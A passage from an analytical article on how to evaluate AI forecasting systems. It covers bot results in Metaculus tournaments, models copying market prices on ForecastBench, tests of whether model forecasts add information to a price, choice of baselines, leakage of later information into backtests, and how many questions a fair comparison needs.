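The Metaculus Cup is open to both people and bots. In the spring 2026 Cup, only two people finished ahead of Preseen's system. According to Astral Codex Ten, Metaculus users then gave a bot a 15% chance of winning the summer Cup. On 20 August, with the summer Cup still running, a bot called laertes was first with 661 points, a human was second with 621, and bots held five of the top ten places.

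De Neufville, who works with Preseen, compares these results to exhibition matches. That is a fair comparison, because with only about fifty questions a season, a lot depends on luck. Partway through the summer Cup, only two of the ten best humans from the spring Cup were in the top ten, and one of Preseen's bots was in 40th place. In Metaculus's Market Pulse contest, which covers only finance, a Preseen bot beat every human. Astral Codex Ten guesses that bots are very slightly better than top people in finance and very slightly worse at everything else.

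### How far does one prompt get?

Metaculus enters its own deliberately simple bots in each FutureEval season. Each one searches for news, adds the results to the shared prompt with the status-quo reminder, asks one model for a forecast five times and combines the answers. They serve as a baseline for measuring how much the more elaborate systems gain from their extra work.

| Season | Place of the best single-prompt bot |
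|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | 4th (GPT-4o) |
| October–December 2024 | 6th (o1-preview) |
| January–March 2025 | 1st (o1) |
| April–June 2025 | 2nd of 96 (o3) |
| Autumn 2025 | 14th of 134 |
| Spring 2026 | 18th of 173 (GPT-5.1) |

For the first four seasons, a plain prompt with a good model matched or beat nearly every system other developers built. Elaborate systems began to pull ahead in autumn 2025, although a Metaculus bot modified to do more of its own searching still placed 10th. Spring 2026 was the first season in which no Metaculus bot made the top ten.

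Part of the early success came from facing weak opponents. Metaculus found that the choice of model mattered most in those seasons, and many developers were not using the best one. By autumn 2025, 34 of the 39 developers who answered a survey were using a leading model. Once most developers had one, the rest of a bot's system started to matter. That autumn the top five elaborate bots beat a single-prompt bot by 5 to 11 points a question. Metaculus estimates that the leading models improve by about 0.9 points a month, so a good system adds roughly as much as nine months of progress in the models.

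The winning bot in spring 2026, GreeneiBot2, ran several research processes in parallel, took screenshots of the web pages that would settle each question, and averaged repeated forecasts. A survey of bot developers from the previous autumn suggests that simple rules are still useful inside such systems. Among the 15 best prize winners, 40% said they calculated base rates explicitly and rigorously, compared with 7% of the lower half of the winners. This is weak evidence, because the developers described their own bots and Metaculus tested many features. In the spring survey, no feature had a statistically significant effect after Metaculus corrected for the number of tests.

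The single-prompt bots also entered the Metaculus Cup, where they were good but not outstanding. In spring 2026 the best one came 33rd of 1,130 entrants, in the top 3%. But most entrants answer only a few questions, and among the 54 who forecast more than three quarters of the questions, 33rd place is below the middle.

### What a tie with people leaves open

Even a perfectly measured tie would not show how much skill either side has. The head-to-head formula makes this easy to see, because any simple rule can be added to it without changing the result:

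100 × ln(bots ÷ Pros) = 100 × ln(bots ÷ rule) − 100 × ln(Pros ÷ rule)

Each name stands for the probability that forecaster gave to what happened. The rule's probability cancels out, so the head-to-head score is the same whether both teams beat the rule by a lot or a little.

Metaculus reports that 33% of the yes/no questions in its spring bot tournament resolved Yes, close to the site's usual share of about 30%. A forecaster who followed that base rate and said 30% every time would have scored about 6 points a question better than one who always said 50%. This small gain suggests that the base-rate rule is fairly weak on these questions and that Pros and bots probably both beat it comfortably, though Metaculus does not report by how much. A no-change rule that looked at each question separately would be harder to beat.

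ForecastBench has the same gap. Bastani and colleagues compare forecasters' scores with a constant 50% forecast. The superforecasters' error was 68% lower than that forecast's, and GPT-4.5's was 60% lower. If a fifth of the questions resolved Yes, the base-rate rule would have a Brier score of 0.16. If we also treat the adjusted scores as ordinary Brier scores, the superforecasters' error would be 49% lower than the rule's, and GPT-4.5's would be 37% lower.

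## Do language models add anything to the market price they are shown?

Entrants to ForecastBench's Tournament ranking receive a recent market price with each market question and can submit it unchanged. This is a much harder rule to beat than a constant forecast. A good score on these questions may therefore mean that a model forecasts well, or only that it copied the price.

In October 2025, Bastani and colleagues found a clear case of a model staying close to the market price it was shown. GPT-4.5 led the models on market questions, although several newer models had entered by then. Its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices in its prompts. It submitted the exact price on 26 of 122 questions, and its forecasts differed from the price by a median of half a percentage point.

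Copying the market price also hid some of the models' progress. The score of a model that copies the price depends on how accurate the price is, so a more capable model gains little. The best score on market questions improved by 0.015 Brier points a year in the Tournament ranking and by 0.036 in the Baseline ranking, where models see no price.

The price in the prompt is usually ten days old by the time forecasts are due, so a model with web access could copy a newer one. Bastani and colleagues point out that a capable model might do this without being told to look up the price.

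### What copying would score

Writing under a pen name, Dominus (2026) calculated in *The Copier Line* what a forecaster would score by submitting the market price unchanged. The analysis uses 423,396 forecasts on resolved market questions, ForecastBench's published code and the ranking as of 11 August.

ForecastBench scores a market question by the difference between the forecaster's squared error and that of the market price on the due date, so anyone who submitted that day's price would get exactly zero. The Forecasting Research Institute averages these differences and turns them into an index:

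index = 100 × (1 − √(average difference + C))

C, the average squared error of the due-date price over all the market questions, was 0.0769. A difference of zero therefore gives 100 × (1 − √0.0769), or 72.26.

The price in the entrants' prompts was ten days older than that one and a little less accurate. On the 3,175 resolved questions for which Dominus had both, the older price had a Brier score of 0.0843 and the newer one 0.0767. Copying the older price adds the difference, 0.0076, under the square root and lowers the index to 70.93, which Dominus calls the copier line.

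| Forecast on market questions | Average squared error, compared with the due-date price | Index |
|---|---|---|
| Cassi, May 2026 version | 0.0220 lower | 76.6 |
| Superforecasters' median | 0.0173 lower | 75.6 |
| Price on the due date | the same | 72.3 |
| Price shown to entrants | 0.0076 higher | 70.9 |

In the published ranking, 204 of the 273 entries (about three quarters) scored no higher than 70.93, the score for submitting the market price unchanged.

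Dominus also tested whether luck could explain the result of each of the 527 entries with at least 50 resolved market questions. With that many tests, a few entries will seem to beat the price by chance, so Dominus used a standard correction that limits the expected share of false findings to 5%. After this correction, 442 entries were significantly worse than the price and none was significantly better.

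Dominus somewhat overstates the result by describing the 442 as losing to the price they were shown. The test compares entries with the due-date price, and a forecaster who copied the shown price would also have done worse than that. The 527 probably also include many versions of the institute's own test models, some of which saw no price.

Without the correction, two entries beat the price: Cassi (p = 0.004), the system at the centre of the July claim that AI had reached parity with superforecasters, and the superforecasters' median forecast (p = 0.017). Chance would also produce about two. Excluding the 437 entries that were clearly worse than the price leaves 90, and 2.5% of 90 is 2.2.

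Dominus argues that the uncorrected results for the superforecasters and Cassi still deserve attention, because other people had singled them out before the analysis. This is a good argument for the superforecasters, who have been the benchmark's human standard since 2024. It is weaker for Cassi, because the institute singled it out in July for ranking first on largely the same forecasts, which makes its p-value too low.

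Dominus lists nine limits to the analysis, and three affect how to read these numbers. A forecast close to the market price may not be a copy, because a good independent forecaster would often land near that price too. The copier line also assumes that a copier answers a typical sample of market questions. About half of those questions have prices within five points of 0% or 100%, which leaves little room to beat the market. Finally, the line moves as C changes.

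The superforecasters' published index on market questions fell from 80.3 in April to 75.6 in August, although their forecasts dated from July 2024 and had not changed. C had risen by 37% because newer questions were harder for the market. One system's April score is therefore not comparable with another's August score, even on the same ranking.

### The same models with and without the price

The institute runs its own test models twice on the same questions, once with the price in the prompt and once without. This is a cleaner comparison than the ranking because only the prompt differs. According to Dominus, the models had a median index of 51.5 without the price, barely above the 50 that a forecaster would get by always answering 50%. With the price, their median was 68.1, below the 70.93 that a forecaster would get by copying the price. The price improved the score in 29 of 30 runs.

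Those are plain models with fixed prompts. In *Agentic Forecasting using Sequential Bayesian Updating of Linguistic Beliefs* (2026), the computer scientist Kevin Murphy presents BLF, a system he built on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. BLF searches the web step by step, revises a probability and a written summary of the evidence after each step, and averages five separate runs. Murphy tested it on 200 resolved ForecastBench market questions from two rounds in autumn 2025. The table uses the same index without the adjustment for difficulty. The first row is the score of a forecaster who knew that 12.5% of the questions resolved Yes and forecast 12.5% for each one.

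| Forecast for the 200 market questions | Without the price | With the price |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate for every question | 66.9 | |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, no search | 67.8 | 78.6 |
| BLF, with search | 77.1 | 84.2 |
| Price alone | | 81.5 |

Without search or the price, Gemini barely beat the base rate. With the price but no search, it scored lower than the price alone, so its adjustments made the forecasts worse overall. Search added about nine points, and BLF with both search and the price is the only configuration listed that beats copying the price.

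In the "without" column, BLF could still look up past prices with a tool that covered Polymarket and Manifold, the source of 170 of the 200 questions. The tool doesn't seem to have helped, because BLF's score rose to 79.1 when Murphy removed it and the other data tools. Search results may also have mentioned prices.

The April version of the paper reports that BLF, after a statistical correction of its forecasts, significantly beat the price, by 85.2 to 81.5. In a later version the scores are 83.8 and 81.5, a gap small enough to be chance with 200 questions. The April version also compared four other systems with the price, including an earlier Cassi entry. All four had seen the price, and none significantly beat it.

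The test was a backtest, so some of BLF's advantage may come from information from after the forecast date. Another model checked the search results that BLF read in one of the two rounds and flagged 1.5% of them as containing such information. The flagged results came from 14 of the 76 questions for which BLF searched.

### Does a forecast help once the price is known?

Comparing a model's score with the market's can't show whether the model adds anything to the price, because a forecaster can score worse than the market and still have information the price doesn't reflect. Suppose that on many questions the price is 70%, and the model is above 70% on half of them and below it on the other half. If both halves resolve Yes equally often, the model's disagreement with the price carries no information. If the questions where the model is above the price resolve Yes 80% of the time and the others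 60%, anyone who knows the price would benefit from knowing the model's forecast.

Economists call the general version of this check an encompassing test. The researcher fits an equation that predicts outcomes from both forecasts:

logit(chance of Yes) = a + b × logit(price) + c × logit(model's forecast)

where logit(p) is ln(p ÷ (1 − p)). If c is zero, the price encompasses the forecast, meaning that it already contains everything useful in it.

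Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026), in *When Do Language Models Add Value?*, use a simpler form, which moves the price part of the way towards the model:

combined forecast = price + w × (model − price)

If the price is 70%, the model's forecast is 55% and the model's weight w is 0.2, the combined forecast is 67%. The best w depends on two averages. A, the average of (model − price)², measures how much the two disagree. M, the average of (model − price) × (price − outcome), is negative when the model tends to be above the price on questions where the price is too low. The best w is −M ÷ A, which lowers the Brier score by M² ÷ A compared with using the price alone.

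For example, if A is 0.04 and M is −0.01, the model's Brier score is 0.02 worse than the price's. But the best weight w on the model's forecast is 0.25, and the resulting mix scores 0.0025 better than the price alone.

This is close to what Tiwari and colleagues found on 4,974 resolved questions. They combined four open models, made by OpenAI and Meta, with an outside forecast (a market price, a crowd's forecast or a statistical projection). The models had no web search, and the researchers set the weights using only questions that had already resolved. *Forecasting Future Language* studied mention markets, where traders bet on whether a speaker will use a particular word. Its model saw the market price before forecasting, and the combined forecast gave 70% weight to the price and 30% to the model's forecast. The table gives Brier scores. Those for the second paper are as quoted by River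 Markets.

| Study | Price or other outside forecast | Best model alone | Mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiwari and colleagues | 0.0757 | 0.0946 | 0.0732 |
| *Forecasting Future Language* (2026) | 0.1402 | 0.1470 | 0.1392 |

In both studies, the models were less accurate than the outside forecast, but combining the two reduced the outside forecast's error slightly, by 3.35% in the first and 0.7% in the second. Tiwari and colleagues report a 95% confidence interval of 1.8% to 4.9% for the first gain. They found larger gains in markets with few traders, which is consistent with prices in busy markets already reflecting most of the information a model has.

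They also found that showing a model the outside forecast roughly halved what it could add, from 0.0015 to 0.0007 Brier points. A model that has seen the price moves towards it, so its forecast reflects less of its own information. Anyone combining the two forecasts should therefore ask the model first and mix in the price afterwards. ForecastBench's Tournament questions instead show the model the price before it answers.

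In *AIA Forecaster*, Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test on their system of the same name, which searches the web. They combined its forecasts with the market price, using fitted weights that had to add up to one. On ForecastBench, where the system had beaten the market, adding the price did not improve its forecasts. On a harder set of questions from busy markets, the price beat the system, but the best mix gave the system about a third of the weight and beat both. This is the most favourable result for a language model in these tests. However, it comes from a backtest by the system's developers, and the ForecastBench part conflicts with the August analysis, in which hardly any entry could match the price.

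Vaticinus Research (2026), in *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price*, reached a much less favourable conclusion from 25 rounds of ForecastBench between July 2024 and May 2026. Its researchers, who also develop forecasting systems, first tried ranking models by c in the equation above. When they split the questions in half at random, the rankings from the two halves had a correlation of only 0.22, compared with 0.87 for rankings by Brier score. If a forecast is nearly a copy of the price, the equation cannot separate their contributions.

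They therefore measured how much better the equation predicts outcomes when it includes the model's forecast as well as the price. They expressed the gain in nats, the unit of a log score with natural logarithms. Adding any forecast, even a random one, slightly improves the fit on the questions used for fitting. This spurious gain averages 1 ÷ 2N for N questions, so they subtracted that amount.

After this correction, the models added about 0.001 nats per forecast, equivalent to raising the probability assigned to the actual outcome from 70% to 70.07%. The gain did not grow over two years of new models, from GPT-3.5 to the GPT-5 series. Superforecasters added about 0.09 nats in the July 2024 round, equivalent to a rise from 70% to about 77%.

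The result for the superforecasters is less certain than the result for the models because it comes from one round of 56 questions, and each person answered only about 28 of them. With so few answers, the correction is only approximate, and the researchers could not check it on separate questions as they did for the models. The superforecasters may also have had newer information than the price. Vaticinus Research gives the price a Brier score of 0.131 on those questions, while Dominus gives the due-date price 0.100 on 57 questions from the same round. If the first figure is for the older price shown to forecasters, some of what the superforecasters appeared to add came from the ten days of news after that price was recorded.

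The near-zero result for the models comes mostly from models that had fixed prompts and could not do their own research. Systems entered by outside teams, many of which search the web, added 0.004 nats on average, but this fell to almost nothing without their best round. The near-zero result also measures each model separately, whereas Tiwari and colleagues pooled four models and adjusted the weights for each source of questions. In both studies, a language model without search added little to a good price.

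### Interest rates

In July 2026, the *Financial Times* compared an AI forecasting system with the market and superforecasters on the Federal Reserve's interest rate decisions since November 2024. The test was a backtest with controls to keep out later information. Good Judgment, whose forecasters took part, reports that the AI did as well as the market but no better.

The AI's written reasons suggest that it got this result by mostly repeating the market price. For the April 2026 meeting, it said it had relied heavily on market-based trackers, and before the September 2025 meeting it listed Polymarket and a tool that derives probabilities from futures prices. The newspaper concluded that the system "does not yet possess the judgment to see where the market errs". However, stated reasons are weak evidence of how the AI made its forecasts.

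Good Judgment says its superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on the Fed's interest rate decisions. Its main example is September 2025, when they put the chance of a cut at 100%, the market was in the low 90s, and the AI was below 90% before it moved closer to the market. The Fed cut, so 100% scored best, but it beat a forecast of 92% by only 0.006 Brier points, and one meeting can't show whether 100% was justified. The Fed has eight scheduled meetings a year, so the test covers at most about 14 decisions, too few to distinguish a good forecaster from one that closely copies the market.

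### Trading profits

Trading profit may be evidence that a model adds something to the market price, because a trader who only copies the price can't make money from it. Astral Codex Ten reported two claims of such profits in July 2026. A founder of Preseen said that its AI had turned $35 into $2 million on the prediction market Kalshi in seven months. Another company, FutureSearch, said it was beating the stock market by 25% with a portfolio designed not to depend on whether the overall market rises or falls.

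The Kalshi claim, if true, is hard to attribute to luck. The money would have grown about 57,000-fold, doubling every two weeks. If every contract traded at its true probability, no betting strategy would have a better than 1 in 57,000 chance of achieving that without adding money. It is still sensible to allow for some luck, because thousands of people trade on Kalshi and the losers rarely talk about it. The only evidence is also what a founder told a blogger. The stock market claim is harder to judge because the post leaves out how long the portfolio has been running and how much its returns vary.

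Even a genuine profit shows only that some prices were wrong and that the trader found them. For example, a model might forecast 100 markets. On 90 of them, the price is exactly right and the model is off by 10 points. On the other 10, the price is 40%, the true chance is 60%, and the model forecasts 60% because it has read news that traders have not yet reacted to. The model's average Brier score is 0.005 worse than the price's. But if it bets only on those 10 markets, it pays 40 cents for contracts worth 60 cents, an expected return of 50%.

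A model can also add information without making a profit. If it correctly puts an event at 52% when the price is 50%, a trading cost of two cents would wipe out the gain.

Astral Codex Ten suggests that speed and diligence explain much of the money AIs make by betting. A skilled person may need hours to find a mispriced market and can then bet only a few thousand dollars before the price corrects, whereas an AI can bet on hundreds of markets a week. Tiwari and colleagues found that models added the most in small, neglected markets like these.

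Most models that have traded in public tests lost money, as they often did betting on football. Murphy cites one test in which six leading models traded with real money and most lost, by 16% to 31% on Kalshi, and another in which only two of seven models made a profit on about 38,000 Polymarket questions. These results don't contradict Preseen's claim, because the models were mostly general-purpose rather than built for trading, but they do show that finding mispriced contracts takes more than a good model. When Astral Codex Ten asked the founder whether the bot could repeat its gains over the next seven months, he said no, because it had already made the easy profits and similar bots were now competing for the rest.

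## Which baselines should a claim of forecasting skill have to beat?

The choice of baseline can decide whether a model appears to have forecasting skill. On Li and colleagues' Polymarket questions, the smaller of two Qwen models (open models from Alibaba) had a Brier score of 0.234. It beat a constant 50% forecast, which scores 0.25, but lost to the base-rate rule, which scored 0.216. Both differences are statistically significant, so a researcher could truthfully report either that the model forecasts better than chance or that it forecasts worse than a rule that ignores the content of the questions.

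### From a coin flip to the market

The table puts the baselines in rough order, from the easiest to beat to the hardest.

| Baseline | What it takes | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| 50% every time | Nothing | Very poor when most questions resolve No |
| Base rate | How often similar questions resolved Yes | Same forecast for every question of a kind |
| No change | The present state, and how often it changes | Misses every change |
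| Recognition or fame | A survey or page views | Reflects past success |
| Ranking favourite | A ranking or ratings | Ignores recent news |
| Simple statistical model | Past results or a data series | Needs plenty of comparable data |
| Market price | The current price | Unreliable when few people trade |
| Skilled people | Time and money | Goes out of date |

The ranking of these baselines changes from one set of questions to another. Fame and official rankings predicted Wimbledon results almost equally well, and superforecasters have beaten market prices on some questions. The no-change rule can score worse than a constant 50% forecast if the forecaster states it with certainty. A model that beats one baseline in the table may therefore lose to one listed above it. The first six take little computation, so there is little reason to report only one.

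Even the top row can be hard to beat. Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, asked 15 models closed-book about 208 questions from Manifold, a play-money prediction market. Just over half resolved Yes. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored 0.273, and the average of all 15 forecasts scored 0.266, so answering 50% every time would have beaten every model and the average. On the 94 questions that resolved after every model's training had ended, Douven's best way of combining the models scored 0.241, compared with 0.249 for always forecasting the base rate of those questions. Douven capped the models' answers at 512 tokens, which left them little room to reason, and they might have done better with more.

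### The least that a claim must beat

The minimum depends on the subject and on what the forecaster could have looked up.

| Subject | Least that any claim must beat | Also, if the model can search the web |
|---|---|---|
| Sport | The higher-rated side, at the rate such favourites won in earlier seasons | The odds at the time of the forecast |
| Elections | The party that holds the seat, at the rate from earlier elections of the same kind | The latest polls, and the market price for major races |
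| Geopolitics | No change, adjusted for the time left | The market price or crowd forecast, if there is one |
| Data series | How often the series did the same thing before | A statistical model run on the latest figures |

A model that has access to betting odds but scores worse than them has made the forecast worse, because it could have copied them. *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* sensibly included the odds as a fifth competitor alongside the four models. A closed-book model has no current odds, so the fair test is to compare it with ratings from about the time its training ended.

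For elections, "the same kind" has to be defined carefully. The president's party nearly always loses House seats in a midterm, so a rate taken from presidential years would have made the no-change rule look worse in 2026 than one taken from past midterms.

Baselines built on fame or rankings rarely apply to geopolitical questions, and many of these questions have no market. The remaining baselines are the base rate and the no-change rule. The main task is choosing comparable cases for the base rate before anyone knows the answers.

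Simple rules are easiest to find for questions built from data series. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel et al., 2025) lists the templates behind ForecastBench's dataset questions. One question is whether a country will have more events of some type, such as riots, in a 30-day period than its monthly average over the past year. Another is whether it will have more than ten times that average. The answer to the second is presumably almost always No, so a single base rate for all dataset questions is much too crude.

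Suppose half the questions come from a template that resolves Yes 45% of the time and half from one that resolves Yes 2% of the time. Forecasting the overall rate of 23.5% for every question gives a Brier score of 0.180. Forecasting each template's own rate gives 0.134, about a quarter lower, without using details of the individual question such as the country it names.

A forecaster can answer a question about a threshold by using how much the series usually moves. If a share typically moves 1.5% a day, it typically moves 1.5% × √20, or about 6.7%, over 20 trading days. Assuming no trend, the chance that it ends more than 10% higher is then about 8%. *LEAF* (2026), a benchmark that gives models news events alongside data series, uses two simpler rules, repeating the last value and forecasting the historical mean. It also includes Chronos-2 and TimesFM 3.0, which are models trained on large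 collections of data series.

Dedicated models like these matter because *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, found little evidence that language-model components improve on them, even though the dedicated models are far smaller than the leading language models. The survey also notes that a well-tuned single-layer linear model once matched many of the leading transformers (the type of neural network behind language models) at forecasting data series. The transformers had looked impressive largely because their baselines were weak.

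### Baselines that mislead

Li and colleagues calculated their base rate from the same outcomes they used for scoring, so no other constant forecast could have scored better. If they had estimated 40% from earlier markets instead of the true 32%, the baseline would have scored about 0.223, and the Claude models' lead over it would have been about 0.007 larger. Hindsight therefore makes the baseline slightly too hard to beat. Using one rate for nine subjects, ranging from weather to cryptocurrency, makes it too easy, because a separate rate for each subject, also set in hindsight, would have scored at least as well.

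A researcher can also choose the baseline after seeing which one the system beats. In one World Cup test, eight of 13 systems did better than Polymarket's favourite but only two did better than BetVictor's, so someone who had seen both results could report either comparison. The only real protection is to name the baseline before seeing any scores.

A loose definition of a tie can also make a baseline easy to match. In 2024 the forecasting company FutureSearch reviewed four papers that had encouraged claims of human-level or superhuman AI forecasting. It disclosed that such results, if true, would make much of its own work obsolete. Its review, *Contra papers claiming superhuman AI forecasting*, begins with *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd*, in which Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues compared the median forecast of 12 models with a human crowd on 31 questions. They treated two forecasters as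 equally good if their Brier scores were within 0.081 of each other. The crowd scored 0.19, so a forecaster could score as badly as 0.271 and still count as its equal. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. By the same standard, someone who gave 72% to everything that happened and 28% to everything that didn't would count as equal to someone who knew every answer.

FutureSearch thought much better of a paper by Danny Halawi and colleagues, whose system searched for information before forecasting. Its main complaint was about the abstract, which reported that the system "nears the crowd aggregate of competitive forecasters". The system scored 0.179 and the crowd 0.149, and Halawi and colleagues elsewhere called a difference of more than 0.02 a large margin. The system's error was 28% lower than that of a constant 50% forecast, while the crowd's was 40% lower.

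The "superhuman" system built by Long Phan and colleagues beat the crowd only after they applied a statistical correction to its forecasts but not to the crowd's. Researchers who adjust a model's probabilities after it has answered should adjust the baseline's in the same way.

How researchers collect questions can also distort the base rate. Researchers who need many resolved questions quickly can have a language model write them from news articles. Journalists mostly write about things that happened, so the answers to these questions lean towards Yes. Paleka and colleagues quote one that asks whether a body would turn up in a trash can on a particular block of Omira Street in Detroit in early November 2024. The base rate for such an event is practically zero, but the answer was Yes. A sensible base-rate forecaster does terribly on questions like this, while a model that has learned to expect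 Yes does very well without forecasting anything.

To test how strong such patterns were, Paleka and colleagues trained a small language model from 2021 on news-based questions with four possible answers, without giving it any documents to read. Its accuracy reached 80%, compared with 25% for guessing, but was only 55% and 59% on questions from Metaculus and Manifold. A small model trained this way would be a useful extra baseline for any set of generated questions.

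Filtering questions by date can also reveal their answers, because a backtest can use only questions that have already resolved. Suppose a researcher in early 2024 picks a resolved question about whether Sudan will have a civil war before 2036. It could not have resolved No by then, so the answer must be Yes. Paleka and colleagues found that this made at least 3.8% of the questions in Halawi and colleagues' set, and at least 10% of another research group's, trivial to answer. If a system got those 3.8% exactly right instead of making its average error on them, its score would improve by about 0.007, nearly a quarter of the system's gap to the crowd. Keeping only questions that could have resolved either way by the day of the test avoids this problem.

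To be a fair baseline, a market price should date from when the model's training ended. On Douven's 208 questions, Manifold's closing prices had a Brier score of 0.098, against 0.266 for the models' average, but traders had learned things up to the last minute that the models could not have known. Douven therefore also looked up each market's price at the time each model's training ended. With prices from August 2025, the latest of those dates, the models' average error was about twice the market's, which puts the market at about 0.13. So later news accounts for roughly a fifth of the market's apparent lead.

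The mismatch can also favour the model. In another paper that FutureSearch reviewed, Elvis Hsieh and colleagues compared market prices from 15 April 2024 with forecasts that their system made on some later date. They had restricted its web searches by date, but such restrictions don't work very well.

### Leakage in backtests

Leaked later information helps the model but usually not the baseline, so it looks like skill. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) measured this leakage in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*. They searched Google for pages dated before each of 393 resolved Metaculus questions opened, and had a language model grade almost 39,000 pages for later information. For 71% of the questions, at least one page strongly indicated the outcome, and for 41%, at least one page revealed it outright. With DuckDuckGo's date filter, the figures were 81% and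 55%. Older questions leaked more because there had been more time for their pages to be updated.

The leaks came from ordinary pages. One was a missile-tracking database, first published in 2017 and updated since. Another was a 2016 article whose list of related stories mentioned a North Korean launch in December 2023. A third was a timeline of conflict between the United States and Iran. It ran to 2025 without mentioning a war, which revealed the answer to a question about whether there would be one by 2024.

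El Lahib and colleagues then had an open OpenAI model forecast 93 yes/no questions from 2025. With pages that contained no later information, it scored 0.242, about the same as with no pages (0.244). With pages graded as major leaks, it scored 0.108, which would look like expert performance. They chose these questions because at least one page revealed the answer to each, so the effect on an ordinary set would be smaller. The same model graded the pages, so it may have misread some of them the same way both times.

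Discarding leaky pages does not remove every leak. Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" with results restricted to before December 2018 and got prominent results about its Institute of Virology, probably because the search engine ranks old pages using current information about what matters. Stated training cutoffs are unreliable too. GPT-4o gave October 2023 as its cutoff, but when told the date was November, it described a meeting between Biden and Xi on 15 November. This may have been a guess, since the press had discussed such a meeting in October. Paleka and colleagues suggest leaving a gap of a few months after the stated cutoff, or using the model's release date instead.

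A common check for memorised answers is to compare a model's scores on questions from before and after its training cutoff. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, show that this check doesn't work. They scored five leading models only on ForecastBench questions that resolved at least 30 days after each model's cutoff, so no model could have memorised an answer. Four of the five still did significantly better on the earlier half of the questions than on the later half, by 0.044 to 0.061 Brier points relative to the crowd, which an auditor would normally read as leakage. The models knew more about the period just after their training ended than about later months.

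Similar scores before and after the cutoff don't show that a model's results are free of leakage. Li and colleagues found that the scores of the Claude models they tested differed by only about 0.03 across the cutoff, with no sign of a sharp drop in accuracy. But Zhang and Stadie prove that a flat pattern like this is compatible with any amount of leakage, from none to the maximum possible, because nobody knows how well a model without leakage would have done on the older questions.

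The gap between large cloud models and small local ones shrank from 35.8% to 8.9% when Douven kept only questions from after every model's cutoff. Memorised answers probably explain part of the drop, but most of the large models also had later cutoffs, which gave them more legitimate background knowledge on the older questions.

Even partial leakage can greatly improve a model's score. Suppose an event happens that the model would have forecast at 40% without leakage, but a half-remembered headline moves its forecast halfway to the truth, to 70%. Its squared error falls from 0.36 to 0.09, a reduction of three quarters.

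Zhang and Stadie propose two fixes for the usual leakage check. Researchers who know a model's training cutoff can look for a sudden jump in error at that date, since error should rise gradually without leakage. Alternatively, they can find a second model whose training ended before any of the questions resolved and whose accuracy fades with time at a similar rate. The first model's extra advantage on old questions then estimates its leakage. These methods found the leakage that Zhang and Stadie planted in test models. On leading models, they detected one clear sign of leakage, and none in five models whose scores had looked suspicious under the usual check.

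To prevent leaks through search, *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) describes a system that filters searches by date, uses a language model to discard pages with later information, cuts off its data tools at the forecast date, and blocks the sites that settle the questions. A cleaner solution is to save the web pages in advance. Epoch AI's *BTF-3* describes a test that FutureSearch built this way, with 1,907 resolved questions and a frozen snapshot of the internet for the models to search. A snapshot still can't remove what a model memorised in training. Only questions about the future avoid both problems, so the World Cup tests are stronger evidence of forecasting skill than a backtest of the same size.

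### Comparing forecasters who answered different questions

Difficulty adjustment can reverse a ranking. On market questions, it subtracts the price's squared error from the forecaster's, so a forecaster with an error of 0.03 where the price's was 0.02 ranks below one with an error of 0.18 where the price's was 0.20.

The Forecasting Research Institute tested the method in simulations, where the forecasters' true order is known. Dominus reports the results as rank correlations with that order, where 1 means a perfect match.

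| Way of ranking forecasters | Rank correlation with the true order |
|---|---|
| Difficulty-adjusted Brier score | 0.91 |
| Peer Score (Metaculus's comparison with other forecasters on the same question) | 0.81 |
| Brier skill score | 0.78 |
| Plain Brier score | 0.64 |

On real rather than simulated questions, Dominus found that when the market's squared error rises by 0.10, the average forecaster's rises by only about 0.067. Subtracting the full 0.10 therefore gives too much credit to people who happen to answer hard questions. This effect is negligible in the most important comparison, where accounting for the superforecasters' mix of questions changes their adjusted score only from −0.0173 to −0.0179.

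On dataset questions, which have no market price, the adjusted scores rank forecasters against one another but don't show whether any of them beats a simple rule. One easy fix would be to enter the no-change rule as another forecaster and score it with the same statistical model.

An average score can hide which questions a forecaster predicts well, even when everyone answers the same questions. Paleka and colleagues imagine 50 questions that are coin flips and 50 about rare events with a 5% chance. One forecaster predicts all the rare-event questions perfectly, says 50% to the rest, and scores 0.125. Another says 5% to every rare event but cuts the error on the coin flips from 0.25 to 0.15, and gets a better score of 0.099. Scoring each group of questions against its own base rate shows that the first forecaster removed all of the error on the rare events and the second removed 40% of the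 error on the coin flips.

### How many questions does it take?

When two forecasters answer the same questions, the right test is a paired one, which uses the difference between their scores on each question. Questions that are hard for one are usually hard for the other, and taking differences cancels out that shared difficulty. In Li and colleagues' results, Claude Opus 4.1 scored 0.183 and Opus 4.6 scored 0.192, with 95% confidence intervals that overlap by more than half, but a paired test found the newer model significantly worse.

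Schröder and colleagues used a paired test for the World Cup. They calculated the difference between two models on each match and averaged the differences. If the models were equally good, each difference would be equally likely to favour either one, so they flipped the signs at random 10,000 times to see how often chance alone produced an average as large as the real one.

Pairing doesn't rescue a small sample, though. Take two forecasters whose accuracy differs by 2.4 percentage points, the gap between the best system and BetVictor's favourites in the test of 13 systems. Suppose that exactly one of them is right on a tenth of the matches, which is plausible if both usually pick the favourite, as the models in *WorldCup Arena* did. Score each match +1 if only the better forecaster is right, −1 if only the other is, and 0 otherwise. The average is 0.024 and the variance is 0.10 − 0.024²,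 or 0.0994. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% level, the number of matches needed is

(1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.0994 ÷ 0.024² ≈ 1,350

where 1.96 is the value for the 5% level and 0.84 the value for 80% power. That is 13 World Cups, or three and a half seasons of the English Premier League. If the two had forecast different matches, they would need about 5,800 each.

With 104 matches, the chance of detecting such a difference is only about 12%. To be reliably detected in a single World Cup, a gap would have to be almost 9 points, much larger than the likely gap between a good model and the bookmaker's favourite. Probabilities carry more information than picks, but small samples are a problem for them too. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review of Metaculus's own analyses and other research, mentions a live test of AIA Forecaster on 64 markets, which its developers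 considered too few to distinguish its performance from the market's. Bastani and colleagues rank a model on ForecastBench only after it has made forecasts for 50 days.

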